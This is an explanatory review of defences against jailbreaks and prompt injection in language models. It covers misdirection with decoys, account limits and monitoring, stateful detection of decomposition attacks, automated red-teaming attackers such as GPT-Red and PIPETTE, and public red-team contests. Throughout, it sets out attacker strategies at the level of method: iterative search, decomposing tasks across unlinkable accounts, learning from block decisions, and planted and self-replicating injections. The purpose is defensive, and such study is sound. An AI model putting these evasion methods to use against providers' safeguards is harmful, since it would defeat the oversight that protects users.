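Decoys are harder to average out because they bias the judge in one direction. A judge that wrongly scores a cooperative tone as success will probably do so again, which may be why sending each prompt three times helped PAIR so little.

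### When attackers can check for themselves

Soosahabi and Namsani exclude cases in which the attacker can verify every attempt directly and with little effort. Agent actions with visible effects are often such cases. For example, an attacker who wants a file can tell that it hasn't arrived, even if the agent claims to have sent it. If checking takes no effort and is always accurate, the attacker in the earlier example has a 99.4% chance of success after 100 attempts, whether the defence blocks or misdirects.

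A defender can respond by faking the effect, for example with a worthless file. This resembles the honeypot, an older security technique in which a fake system attracts intruders and records what they do. But attackers can learn to recognise honeypots. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that Rouxii, an AI agent for security testing, identified openly available honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt described what to look for, and in 19% without that description.

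How hard it is to check a jailbreak's output depends on the request. A program can test in seconds whether code breaks into a test machine, but instructions for a chemical process are far harder to verify. Even then, an attacker only needs to discard decoys, which a person may be able to do quickly. In Simko and colleagues' study, people rated the decoys 1.5 out of 4 for making sense and the harmful replies 3.7.

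### Better judges and newer attackers

A judge that accepts fewer decoys usually also misses more genuine successes. The table shows the cap calculated from measured error rates, again assuming a defence that misses 5% of harmful answers. The two panels combine the verdicts of Soosahabi and Namsani's six judges.

| Attacker's judge | Decoys accepted | Successes missed | Cap with one check | Cap with ten checks |
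|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient panel (three of six must agree) | 71% | 3% | 7% | 50% |
| Simko and colleagues' reasoning model | 36% | 22% | 10% | 66% |
| Strict panel (four of six, with a higher passing score) | 8% | 18% | 35% | 99% |

Misdirection is almost useless against an attacker who uses the strict panel and can make ten checks. A better filter, one that misses only 1% of harmful answers, restores some of the protection by lowering the strict panel's cap with one check from 35% to 9%. The comparison with the reasoning model is rough, because Simko and colleagues used different decoys and some of their harmful answers may not have been usable.

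Defenders can use better judges too. When Tan and colleagues used their detailed judge to filter the final answers from one open model, the success rate of their own attack fell from 86% to 1%. However, they did not adapt the attack to the filter or report how many harmless answers the filter would block.

Most of the attacking models in these experiments were old or small. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the GPTFuzz attacks, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks, and Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini throughout. A current model might detect that a reply is empty, ask for details or test what it received. But a stronger judge is not enough by itself. GPT-5 gave ProAct's decoys an average of 4.5 out of 5 for compliance, only slightly below the 4.8 from GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5 had no warning about decoys, however, and the results for Rouxii suggest that a specific warning can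 make a large difference.

### Honest users and the case against deception

Misdirection also sends decoys to people whose harmless requests the filter flags by mistake. Suppose 100 of every million requests are attacks, and the filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. For every million requests, about 95 decoys then go to attackers and 1,000 to honest users. As with the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, the honest users may trust the answer because they aren't told that a filter acted.

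Neither Soosahabi and Namsani nor Zhao and colleagues studied this harm. Zhao and colleagues say that ProAct does not affect usefulness, because two models scored the same with and without it on IFEval, a test of following instructions. But ProAct acts only after a refusal, and IFEval's tasks give a model little reason to refuse. Harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake would be a fairer test.

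Developers' published rules for their models also leave little room for decoys. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) requires either a refusal or a "safe completion" for certain harmful requests. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, includes honesty among the core values Anthropic wants its models to have. A passage quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* rules out even white lies. Soosahabi and Namsani suggest that a separate model could write the decoys, partly because teaching a general model when to mislead could make it less reliable elsewhere. A provider could then avoid training its main model to mislead, but users would still receive a false answer from the same product.

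The best arguments for deception are that security teams have long used honeypots and that an attacker has no right to an accurate reply. But an ordinary honeypot is a separate system that honest users have no reason to visit, while a chatbot's decoys appear where people expect real answers. If users know that any answer might be a decoy, they have less reason to trust the real ones. Announcing the use of decoys might deter some attackers, but users still wouldn't know which answers to doubt.

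Soosahabi and Namsani think misdirection may suit systems in which agents deal only with other software, because there is no person to confuse. But attackers can often check results easily in such systems. They also propose sending decoys only after detecting a pattern of repeated malicious prompts, which would spare most people whose single harmless request triggers the filter. Someone who keeps rephrasing a legitimate question could still look much like an attacker.

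## Limiting attempts and detecting the search itself

An attacker who searches for a jailbreak or an injection usually fails many times first, and the provider can record those failures. In the LLMail-Inject challenge, teams made between 89 and 506 attempts on average before their first success, depending on the detector. A provider can interrupt a search this long even if it misses most attempts. If it has a 5% chance of noticing each failed attempt and suspends the account as soon as it notices one, an attacker has about a 1% chance of making 88 failed attempts without being suspended.

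### How a limit and a detector combine

Suppose each attempt works with probability p, and the provider detects each failed attempt with probability d and closes the account. In each round, the attacker succeeds with probability p, loses the account with probability (1 − p)d, and otherwise tries again. With no limit on attempts, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

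A limit of N attempts multiplies this by 1 − ((1 − p)(1 − d))^N, the chance that the attacker either succeeds or loses the account within N attempts. The table shows the attacker's chance of success for p = 1%.

| Chance of detecting each failure | 20 attempts allowed | 100 attempts allowed | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% | 17% | 44% | 50% |
| 5% | 12% | 17% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

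A strict limit matters most when detection is weak. At a detection rate of 5%, the attacker lasts about 17 attempts on average, so removing a limit of 100 attempts makes no visible difference.

The formula also gives an upper bound on the chance of success for an attacker who learns, provided that p is their highest chance of success on any attempt and d is their lowest chance of detection. If the attacker uses feedback to raise p to 5% and reduce d to 2%, their chance of success without a limit on attempts rises from 17% to 72%. Delaying a suspension makes it harder for attackers to learn what the provider detects, which helps keep d high.

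These figures are for one account. If an attacker has a 17% chance with each account, four accounts give them about an even chance and 25 give them 99%. How hard it is to get another account therefore matters as much as how well the detector works.

### Making new accounts harder to get

A rate limit, which caps the number of requests per hour or day, only slows a search. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 459 attempts for a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, which takes 23 days at 20 attempts a day. Providers also can't set such a low limit for everyone, because developers and agents may have good reasons to send thousands of requests.

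Charging for access makes attackers pay for each new account. The attacker in the example above uses about six accounts on average, so at $20 each, a success costs about $120. This would deter only casual attackers. Identity checks can be a bigger obstacle, because a banned user can't simply buy a new identity from the provider.

OpenAI requires such checks for its most sensitive cybersecurity features. According to an OpenAI help page, individuals who want trusted access need a paid plan and a hardware security key. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that they must also pass a government ID check. People who don't meet the requirements can still use ChatGPT with the standard restrictions.

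Identity checks can also make safeguards less of a burden on legitimate users, because the provider can relax them for people it has verified while staying strict with everyone else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often Astra could write code to prove that a software flaw is exploitable. It completed 2.4% of these tasks under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for security work. Anthropic has taken a stricter approach with Claude Fable 5. In a post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says it expects to block activities such as penetration testing until it can better restrict them to "known good actors".

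The checks exclude people who can't afford a subscription or don't want to hand over identity documents. They also give attackers a reason to steal verified accounts, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities as a threat.

### Monitoring accounts at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies filter individual requests and also look for misuse across many requests. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes repeated attempts and users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. When OpenAI judges an account higher-risk, it has the model refuse most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests that the model would normally allow, and gives its monitoring systems more context to examine. This gives a provider an option between doing nothing and suspending someone who may be innocent.

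OpenAI may also disable a user's account, ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, according to a statement reposted in The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*. Anthropic says it investigates patterns of violations and takes action against accounts.

Bans can be useful even after an attack has succeeded. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help, so one harmful answer would probably not be enough. In the example with p = 1% and d = 5%, an attacker has about a 0.5% chance of getting three harmful answers from one account before losing it. If they find a reusable jailbreak that works half the time, the chance rises to 86%.

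In a post about access to its Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic says it suspects that no provider can currently prevent all jailbreaks. It therefore tries to make them either narrow or very hard to find, and relies on monitoring to shut down successful attacks quickly. Its proposed severity scale gives a jailbreak a lower score for ease of use if it takes skilled prompting and many retries.

OpenAI reports how the results of one jailbreak test vary with the attacker's budget, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt. The test covers the model without the filters and account measures that a product would add. OpenAI keeps some details of those safeguards in an internal report because they could help attackers, so outsiders can't use OpenAI's own detection rates in a calculation like the one above.

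Monitoring also affects honest users. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model's additional checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long agent tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Ending a session after repeated flags

A single flag is weak evidence of an attack, so a provider might end a session only after several flags. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on data from an online game run by the security company Lakera. Players try to make a chatbot reveal a password, and later levels add stronger defences. Players must enter the password to advance, so the game reliably shows which attacks succeeded. In just over five weeks in 2024, 15,448 players sent about 280,000 prompts to three OpenAI models that are now old.

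Pfister and colleagues evaluate whole sessions instead of single prompts. Their attacker failure rate is the share of attackers who never succeed, and their session completion rate is the share of legitimate sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. They combine security and usefulness into one score:

(1 − λ) · security + λ · usefulness

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much weight legitimate users get. Measuring whole sessions makes the harm to these users easier to see. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of requests, about 18% of 20-request sessions will contain at least one block.

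The researchers found that if the combined defence had ended each session at the third flag, it would have stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every defence. This figure probably overstates the protection, because if the players had known about the rule, they might have avoided obvious attempts or started a new session after two flags.

The effect on legitimate users is harder to estimate from this experiment. Pfister and colleagues wrote 60 harmless prompts designed to trigger the defences, then combined them at random into sessions as long as the attackers' sessions. But real false alarms are likely to be concentrated among people whose work resembles an attack. A user with a 1% chance of a false flag on each request has about a 0.1% chance of three or more false flags in 20 requests. A security researcher with a 20% chance on each request has a 79% chance. A rule that seems harmless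 for the average user could therefore make the service unusable for some security researchers.

Counting blocked requests also misses some of the harm to ordinary users. When the developers added instructions to protect the password, the model gave shorter and noticeably different answers to ordinary requests, even when it didn't refuse them.

### Detecting similar queries

An attacker may avoid individual flags but still send many inputs that closely resemble each other. Stateful detection looks for this pattern. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a version for image classifiers, which works as follows:

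1. The service stores each query in a temporary buffer.
2. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, so that images that look alike get similar lists.
3. For every new image, the service calculates the average distance to the most similar images in the buffer.
4. If this distance is below a threshold, the service flags the query as part of a possible attack.

The service can then ban the user immediately or after a random number of further queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images sent in random order.

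But real users don't send images in random order. Someone uploading frames from a video will send many that look alike. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) identifies such unexpected similarity between harmless queries as a source of false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) therefore also examines how the classifier's scores change over time, because an attacker chooses each query based on earlier results.

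*Blacklight* (2020) criticises the 2019 method for being too slow for large collections of images and for clearing its buffer after each detection, which means it catches only a small share of an attack's queries. A persistent attacker with several accounts could continue the attack. Blacklight instead compares short fingerprints calculated from slightly simplified pixel values. Blacklight reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

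Those attacks did not take the detector into account. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that such defences remained vulnerable. Attackers who know that a service compares queries can make theirs different enough to avoid detection. The service can respond by also flagging queries that are less alike, but it will then flag more honest users.

### Stateful detection for language models

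Similarity is a less reliable clue in text. An attacker can rewrite a request completely without changing its purpose, while an ordinary app may send thousands of requests that differ by only a few words. A detector for language models therefore has to compare the purpose of requests as well as their wording.

Much of the recent research concerns decomposition attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless and combines the answers. The model may never refuse any of these requests, so counting flags won't reveal the attacker. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested these attacks on questions that are difficult for weaker, unrestricted models and that stronger models refuse to answer. The attacks evaded detectors that examined one prompt at a time, but monitoring all of a user's requests together showed some promise.

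In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to detect decomposition without any account data. Their system stores two representations of every request, one for its literal meaning and one for its likely purpose. They trained the second so that fragments of the same harmful task end up close together, even if they are worded very differently. If a new request is almost identical to an old one, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if its purpose is close enough to that of any stored request.

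TwinGate blocked at least one fragment in more than 76% of harmful tasks, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, the first block came at the 2.65th fragment on average, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers before it. Even a 0.2% false alarm rate would mean that a service with a million harmless requests a day wrongly blocks 2,000 of them.

A later paper with the same lead author, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is much more pessimistic. It considers an attacker who uses accounts that the provider can't connect. The researchers built 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. A request from the attacker may then be identical in purpose to one from an honest user, differing only in who receives the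 other pieces.

Even a perfect detector of purpose can't tell these requests apart. If honest users keep returning under accounts the provider recognises, the provider can block certain requests from new accounts with little effect on those users. But if honest users also arrive under new accounts, it has to block them along with the attackers. In this data, stopping every task would require blocking about 17.5% of the honest requests for the same code, and stopping a quarter of the tasks would require blocking 2.2%.

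Those figures assume the attacker never retries. If they retry, the repetition formula gives their chance of getting each piece, and multiplying these chances gives the chance of collecting them all. For example, an attacker who needs three pieces, each of which gets through half the time, will collect all three 12.5% of the time with one attempt per piece and 91% with five.

The attacker can also learn from being blocked. In simulations, an attacker who always presented requests the same way succeeded on 47.2% of tasks, while one who used only the allow-or-block decisions to choose a better presentation succeeded on 99.4%. The provider cannot learn as much from its own decisions, because a block does not show whether the person it stopped was an attacker.

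Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested ten policies, including a version of TwinGate, and allowed each to block at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest users. This does not contradict the original TwinGate paper, because matching requests are the hardest possible cases and that paper's test contained far fewer of them relative to ordinary traffic. A hypothetical defence given information on which accounts pooled their answers stopped every attack without blocking any honest request. Linking accounts reliably would therefore help more than interpreting each request better.

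### Defences that learn during an attack

Defenders can also use an attacker's failed attempts to improve a defence. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) put a small model in front of the target to rewrite every prompt. They first trained it to turn jailbreak prompts back into the plain harmful requests behind them, which the target is more likely to refuse. They then rewarded it when the target refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones well.

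The small rewriter model keeps learning after deployment. When the target refuses a prompt, the system treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriter to make the target more likely to refuse similar ones. The system updates the rewriter after every five inputs and also trains it on old examples so that it doesn't forget how to handle harmless requests.

Because an attacker sends many similar prompts, these updates could push the rewriter too far in one direction. Kaneko and colleagues therefore split each update g into a part that points the same way as recent updates, g∥, and a part that is new, g⊥. They apply

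g′ = λg∥ + g⊥

with λ = 0.01, so the system almost ignores the repeated part. Removing this step raised attack success rates more than removing any other component they tested.

The table shows average success rates for the iterative attacks, which include PAIR and TAP, as scored by one automatic judge. The averages cover four attacks on GPT-4o mini and five on each of the other models.

| Target | No defence | Rewriter without further learning | Rewriter that keeps learning |
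|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94% | 55% | 32% |

Continued learning reduced success rates by 15 to 23 percentage points. With it, the target's outputs on harmless questions fit the reference answers very slightly less well than with the fixed rewriter, but better than with no rewriter. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that attacks succeed less often when the target remembers earlier rounds.

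It isn't clear how much of the gain came from following a particular search. The rewriter kept learning throughout a test set of thousands of prompts, so it could apply what it learned from one attack to the next. Continued learning also helped against two fixed attacks, which suggests some of the gain came from general practice.

Because the system uses refusals as labels, it learns to refuse harmless requests if the target wrongly refuses similar ones, and a malicious user might provoke such refusals deliberately. A successful jailbreak triggers no update because the target did not refuse. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work against new kinds of attack and that constant updates require extra computing power.

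### Attacks without a visible search

All these measures depend on the provider seeing the failures and connecting them. An attacker who uses a published jailbreak may succeed on the first attempt, leaving no failures to detect. Anthropic's draft severity scale therefore gives publicly known techniques the highest score for discoverability and those that a trusted reporter keeps confidential a score of zero. Once a jailbreak is shared, the provider has to find and fix the weakness quickly. Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock, and OpenAI tests each new model against the jailbreaks it already knows.

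Practising on a replica or training an attacking model elsewhere can also keep the failures out of the provider's sight.

With indirect injections, failed attempts appear in the accounts of innocent users. An attacker who plants text on a popular web page might reach a thousand people's agents once each. No account would show a suspicious series of attempts, and a provider that suspended flagged accounts would punish the victims. An attacker could also plant text just to get other people suspended.

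A provider could instead group attempts by the text itself or the page it came from, and warn or block every agent that encounters it. The provider would have to compare content from many users, which raises privacy concerns and is impossible when people run an open model on their own machines. Even a large provider can't always connect the requests it receives. OpenAI reports that when it monitors agents for unauthorised actions, some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can check each request but can't reconstruct the whole task or pause it automatically.

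## Defenders who run the same search with better feedback

A developer can run the attack loop on its own model in private, without risking account suspension for failed attempts. It can read signals that most outsiders never see, such as full reasoning traces, and then train the model on the attacks it finds. But an attacker needs only one input that works, while a developer has to find and fix as many kinds of weakness as possible before anyone else discovers them.

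Google DeepMind (2025) built an automated system to attack its Gemini models, partly because searching by hand was "slow and inefficient". Google also deliberately limits the feedback in some of its tests. One attack in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* is a version of TAP that uses the target's text but not its probability scores. An attacker with full access should find more weaknesses, but a restricted one better shows what outsiders could achieve.

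### The attacking model for ChatGPT Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's browser, and its agent can read pages, click and type for the user. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it searches for injections that work on this agent:

1. An attacking model writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the text.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
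4. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection and runs the simulation again.

The attacking model repeats these steps several times before it commits to a final attack. OpenAI also trains it with reinforcement learning on its successes and failures.

OpenAI says the agent's reasoning traces, which outside users can't see, give its attacker model an "asymmetric advantage". This is plausible, because a trace can show whether the agent recognised an injection or overlooked it. But OpenAI published no success rates or comparison with an attacker that saw only the agent's actions, so the size of the advantage is unknown. OpenAI does report that the attacker model found strategies absent from outside reports and from its human red-teaming, in which people test a system by attacking it.

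When the attacking model discovers a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, prioritising attacks that currently succeed. It also uses the records to improve its monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique on real users, it can imitate the technique in the simulator and so use the outsiders' attempts as feedback for the defence.

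### Self-play and the training of GPT-5.6

For GPT-Red, its later attacking model, OpenAI trained the attacker and several defending models at the same time, a method called self-play. Wallace and colleagues describe one round as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defending model, a goal for the attack and a place to put it, such as one search result.
2. GPT-Red tests versions of its attack on the defending model and submits one.
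3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker could not reach. These earn no reward.
4. The system inserts the attack, and the defending model continues its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defending model earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

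The defending model can't earn rewards by refusing everything, because it must also finish its task. Once it learns to resist one approach, GPT-Red has to find another. In a smaller experiment, GPT-Red's predecessor repeatedly became less successful as the defender improved, then recovered with new strategies.

Wallace and colleagues also trained a small defending model against each of three attackers and compared the results. The first attacker could not query the defender, the second could query it but was not trained, and the third was trained through self-play. The defender that faced the third attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Better feedback for the attacker seems to have produced a better defence, although the third attacker was also the only one that was trained.

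OpenAI trained GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5, then used it to write attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues split one set of attacks, using the weaker half for training and keeping the stronger half for testing. They also held back whole sets of tasks, including all those in which an agent writes code. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's summary of the work.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
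|---|---|
| Stronger attacks and held-back tasks | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% in the best case |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the Gray Swan competition scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from that competition, replayed | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
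| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |

The first row looks worst partly because Wallace and colleagues chose attacks that had already proved strong. The replayed human attacks are an easier test because they are static and were written for older models. The second row is more demanding because GPT-Red could try each attack on GPT-5.6 before submitting it. But the 4% is an average over attempts. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 17 independent attempts.

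GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the tests, so a different attacker might do better against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less practice with images, long conversations and jailbreaks. Grading errors and ambiguous tasks also affect the scores. But real attacks would face the additional safeguards in OpenAI's products. Wallace and colleagues found no loss of normal capabilities and no rise in unnecessary refusals that would explain the improvement.

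OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company, but outsiders can train attackers too. *AutoPI* reports that the attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, which was trained partly against GPT-5.6 models, has been released. Its developers could not see the models' hidden reasoning, but OpenAI's safeguards evidently did not stop the training.

### When more attacks produced a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on the additional attacks that better feedback finds makes a model more robust. The researchers ran two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection.

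They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, in which the agent copies the actions it takes when no injection is present. They also built their own attacker, which earns extra rewards for new techniques. The table shows how often attacks hijacked each trained agent on 40 new tasks. Each figure is for the most successful of three attacks, two of which could revise their text over about 250 attempts.

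| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collections gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer. Only the first row shows a large difference, with 19 hijacked tasks out of 40 compared with 11, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. If the two collections were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The other three gaps are only one or two tasks each, and on Llama the two collections were almost the same size. Zorz also notes that the researchers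 chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary use.

PIPETTE's attacker collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and they produced the best defence in every row, so the study does not show that large collections are harmful. He and colleagues think variety explains the difference. An attacker rewarded for every success has little reason to abandon a trick that works, and may reuse it on many tasks. Both older attackers include measures to encourage variety, but those measures respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer learned to satisfy its own by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

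He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had already reported signs of this problem in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. After they trained Qwen3-4B on fixed attacks and on RL-Hammer's, the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The RL-Hammer attacks had clustered around two templates. Even so, the average success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so training on repetitive attacks was still much better than no training.

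### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE tries to measure differences in technique directly. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and a program reduces these descriptions to a smaller set of recurring techniques. Another model then judges how fully the known techniques explain a new attack, on a scale E from 0 to 1. The attacker earns

extra reward = S × (1 − E)

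where S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A reworded copy of an old attack has an E close to 1 and earns almost nothing extra.

To check the result, He and colleagues measured how well each collection explained a family of attacks that none of the attackers had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection scored about 0.2 and PIPETTE's about 0.6. This supports their explanation, but PIPETTE's collection also differed in size and sampling method. A stronger test would train agents on collections of attacks that differ only in variety.

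A simple example shows why the number of techniques covered in training matters so much. Suppose ten techniques work against an agent, training makes it immune to some of them, and an attacker tries the ten in random order. If training has covered two, the attacker needs 1.2 tries on average to find one that still works, even if the developer trained on thousands of examples of those two. If training has covered nine, the attacker still needs only 5.5 tries on average.

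The best search for an attacker may therefore be a poor one for a developer. *AutoPI* compares two strategies, each with a budget of 529 attempts per task. Refining one strong template succeeded on 67% of the tasks but used only 20 of the 34 techniques in the catalogue. Working through the catalogue succeeded on 43% and used 31 techniques. An attacker would choose the first strategy, but a developer looking for training data would probably do better with the second, although the researchers did not test this by training a model.

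According to *AutoPI*, large developers have met the same problem. Google rewards the system that attacks Gemini 4 for finding new techniques rather than new wordings. Anthropic found that training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions hidden in text the user had pasted.

Success and variety do not always conflict. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the trained attackers that succeeded more often also produced more varied attacks. However, that paper measures variety by comparing the texts of whole attacks. He and colleagues consider this unreliable because two attacks can look very different and still use the same technique.

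The developer can also get better feedback on the defence. An ordinary yes-or-no reward gives the same zero to an agent that ignores an injection but abandons the user's task as to one that obeys the attacker. In the copying experiments, Llama became harder to hijack partly by becoming less useful. Its completion rate on clean tasks fell from 40% to about 16% with the two older collections, and to 30% with PIPETTE's.

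PIPETTE's own training method uses the fact that the developer knows exactly which text is the injection. For each token in the agent's response, it calculates

log [P(token | told to ignore the injection) / P(token | told to obey it)]

and rewards tokens for which this is high. The agent thus learns which parts of a response were right, as well as whether the whole run succeeded. With this method, both models completed slightly more clean tasks than they had before any training. On GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model, the strongest attack's success rate fell from 92.5% to 10%. That attack used small models to write and judge its attempts, and they had no instructions about how PIPETTE works, so a better-informed attacker might still do considerably better.

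### From discovery to repair

Finding a weakness first helps only if the developer can repair it before outsiders find it too. Suppose that the developer takes an average time A to discover a particular weakness, outsiders take an average time B, and a repair takes a further time d. If each side is equally likely to make the discovery on any given day, the chance that the repair arrives first is

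B/(A + B) × e^(−d/B)

If the developer takes an average of one month to find a flaw, outsiders take an average of ten, and a repair takes two, the developer has a 74% chance of repairing the flaw before outsiders find it. Doubling the developer's search speed raises the chance to 78%, while halving the repair time raises it to 82%. Once a developer searches much faster than outsiders, it gains more from quicker repairs than from an even better search.

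Changing a rule outside the model is quicker than retraining the model. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes rules that Google can change with a configuration update and uses for "point fixes". These rules can block a pattern of text, clean up web addresses, restrict combinations of tools or require the user's confirmation. A rule that blocks one pattern of text may fail as soon as an attacker rewords the injection. Requiring confirmation before every payment doesn't depend on the wording, but it interrupts every user who wants to make a payment.

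Google generates variants of each new attack so that its defences cover more than the original example. It uses some variants to retrain its detectors and keeps others for testing. It then simulates attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with and without the new defence. If the variants are only rewordings, both the training and the test will miss other techniques, which is the problem He and colleagues describe.

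Neither Google nor OpenAI says how long its repairs take. By the time OpenAI described the Atlas attacker, it had already given all users a version of the agent trained on the new attacks. Improvements to OpenAI's general models arrive with new releases. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed their hardest direct-injection test one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier.

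Developers sometimes disclose a weakness before a lasting fix is ready. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. OpenAI saw this only in simulations and said it would train future models to resist it. In the meantime, outside commentators advised companies to limit which agents can write or send anything. These limits would also contain many other injections, but they make the agents less useful.

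### What public contests give each side

Contests let developers see attacks that their own systems may not try. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its public contest platform with $300,000 in prizes for indirect injections. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. The sponsors can collect successful attacks and the failed attempts that led to them, as a provider can from its own logs, but without putting real users at risk.

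Contest entrants can practise with feedback and no risk of losing an account. The new platform offers beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route to paid testing work. This practice could also help someone who later attacks real products, and techniques from earlier contests have worked on several models. New scenarios appeared every week, so a contest can reveal weaknesses faster than a developer can retrain a model.

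Gray Swan limits this risk by offering the public only models with safeguards. Its private contests sometimes use models without safeguards, but admit only vetted people who have signed confidentiality agreements. Participants can study weaknesses in more detail, and the developer has time to fix them before the results spread.

Fewer people are able and willing to test the strongest models, because models have become much more robust since 2024 and attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first contest, held that year, skilled entrants could usually jailbreak even the most robust models within about a day. Gray Swan's community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep members involved.
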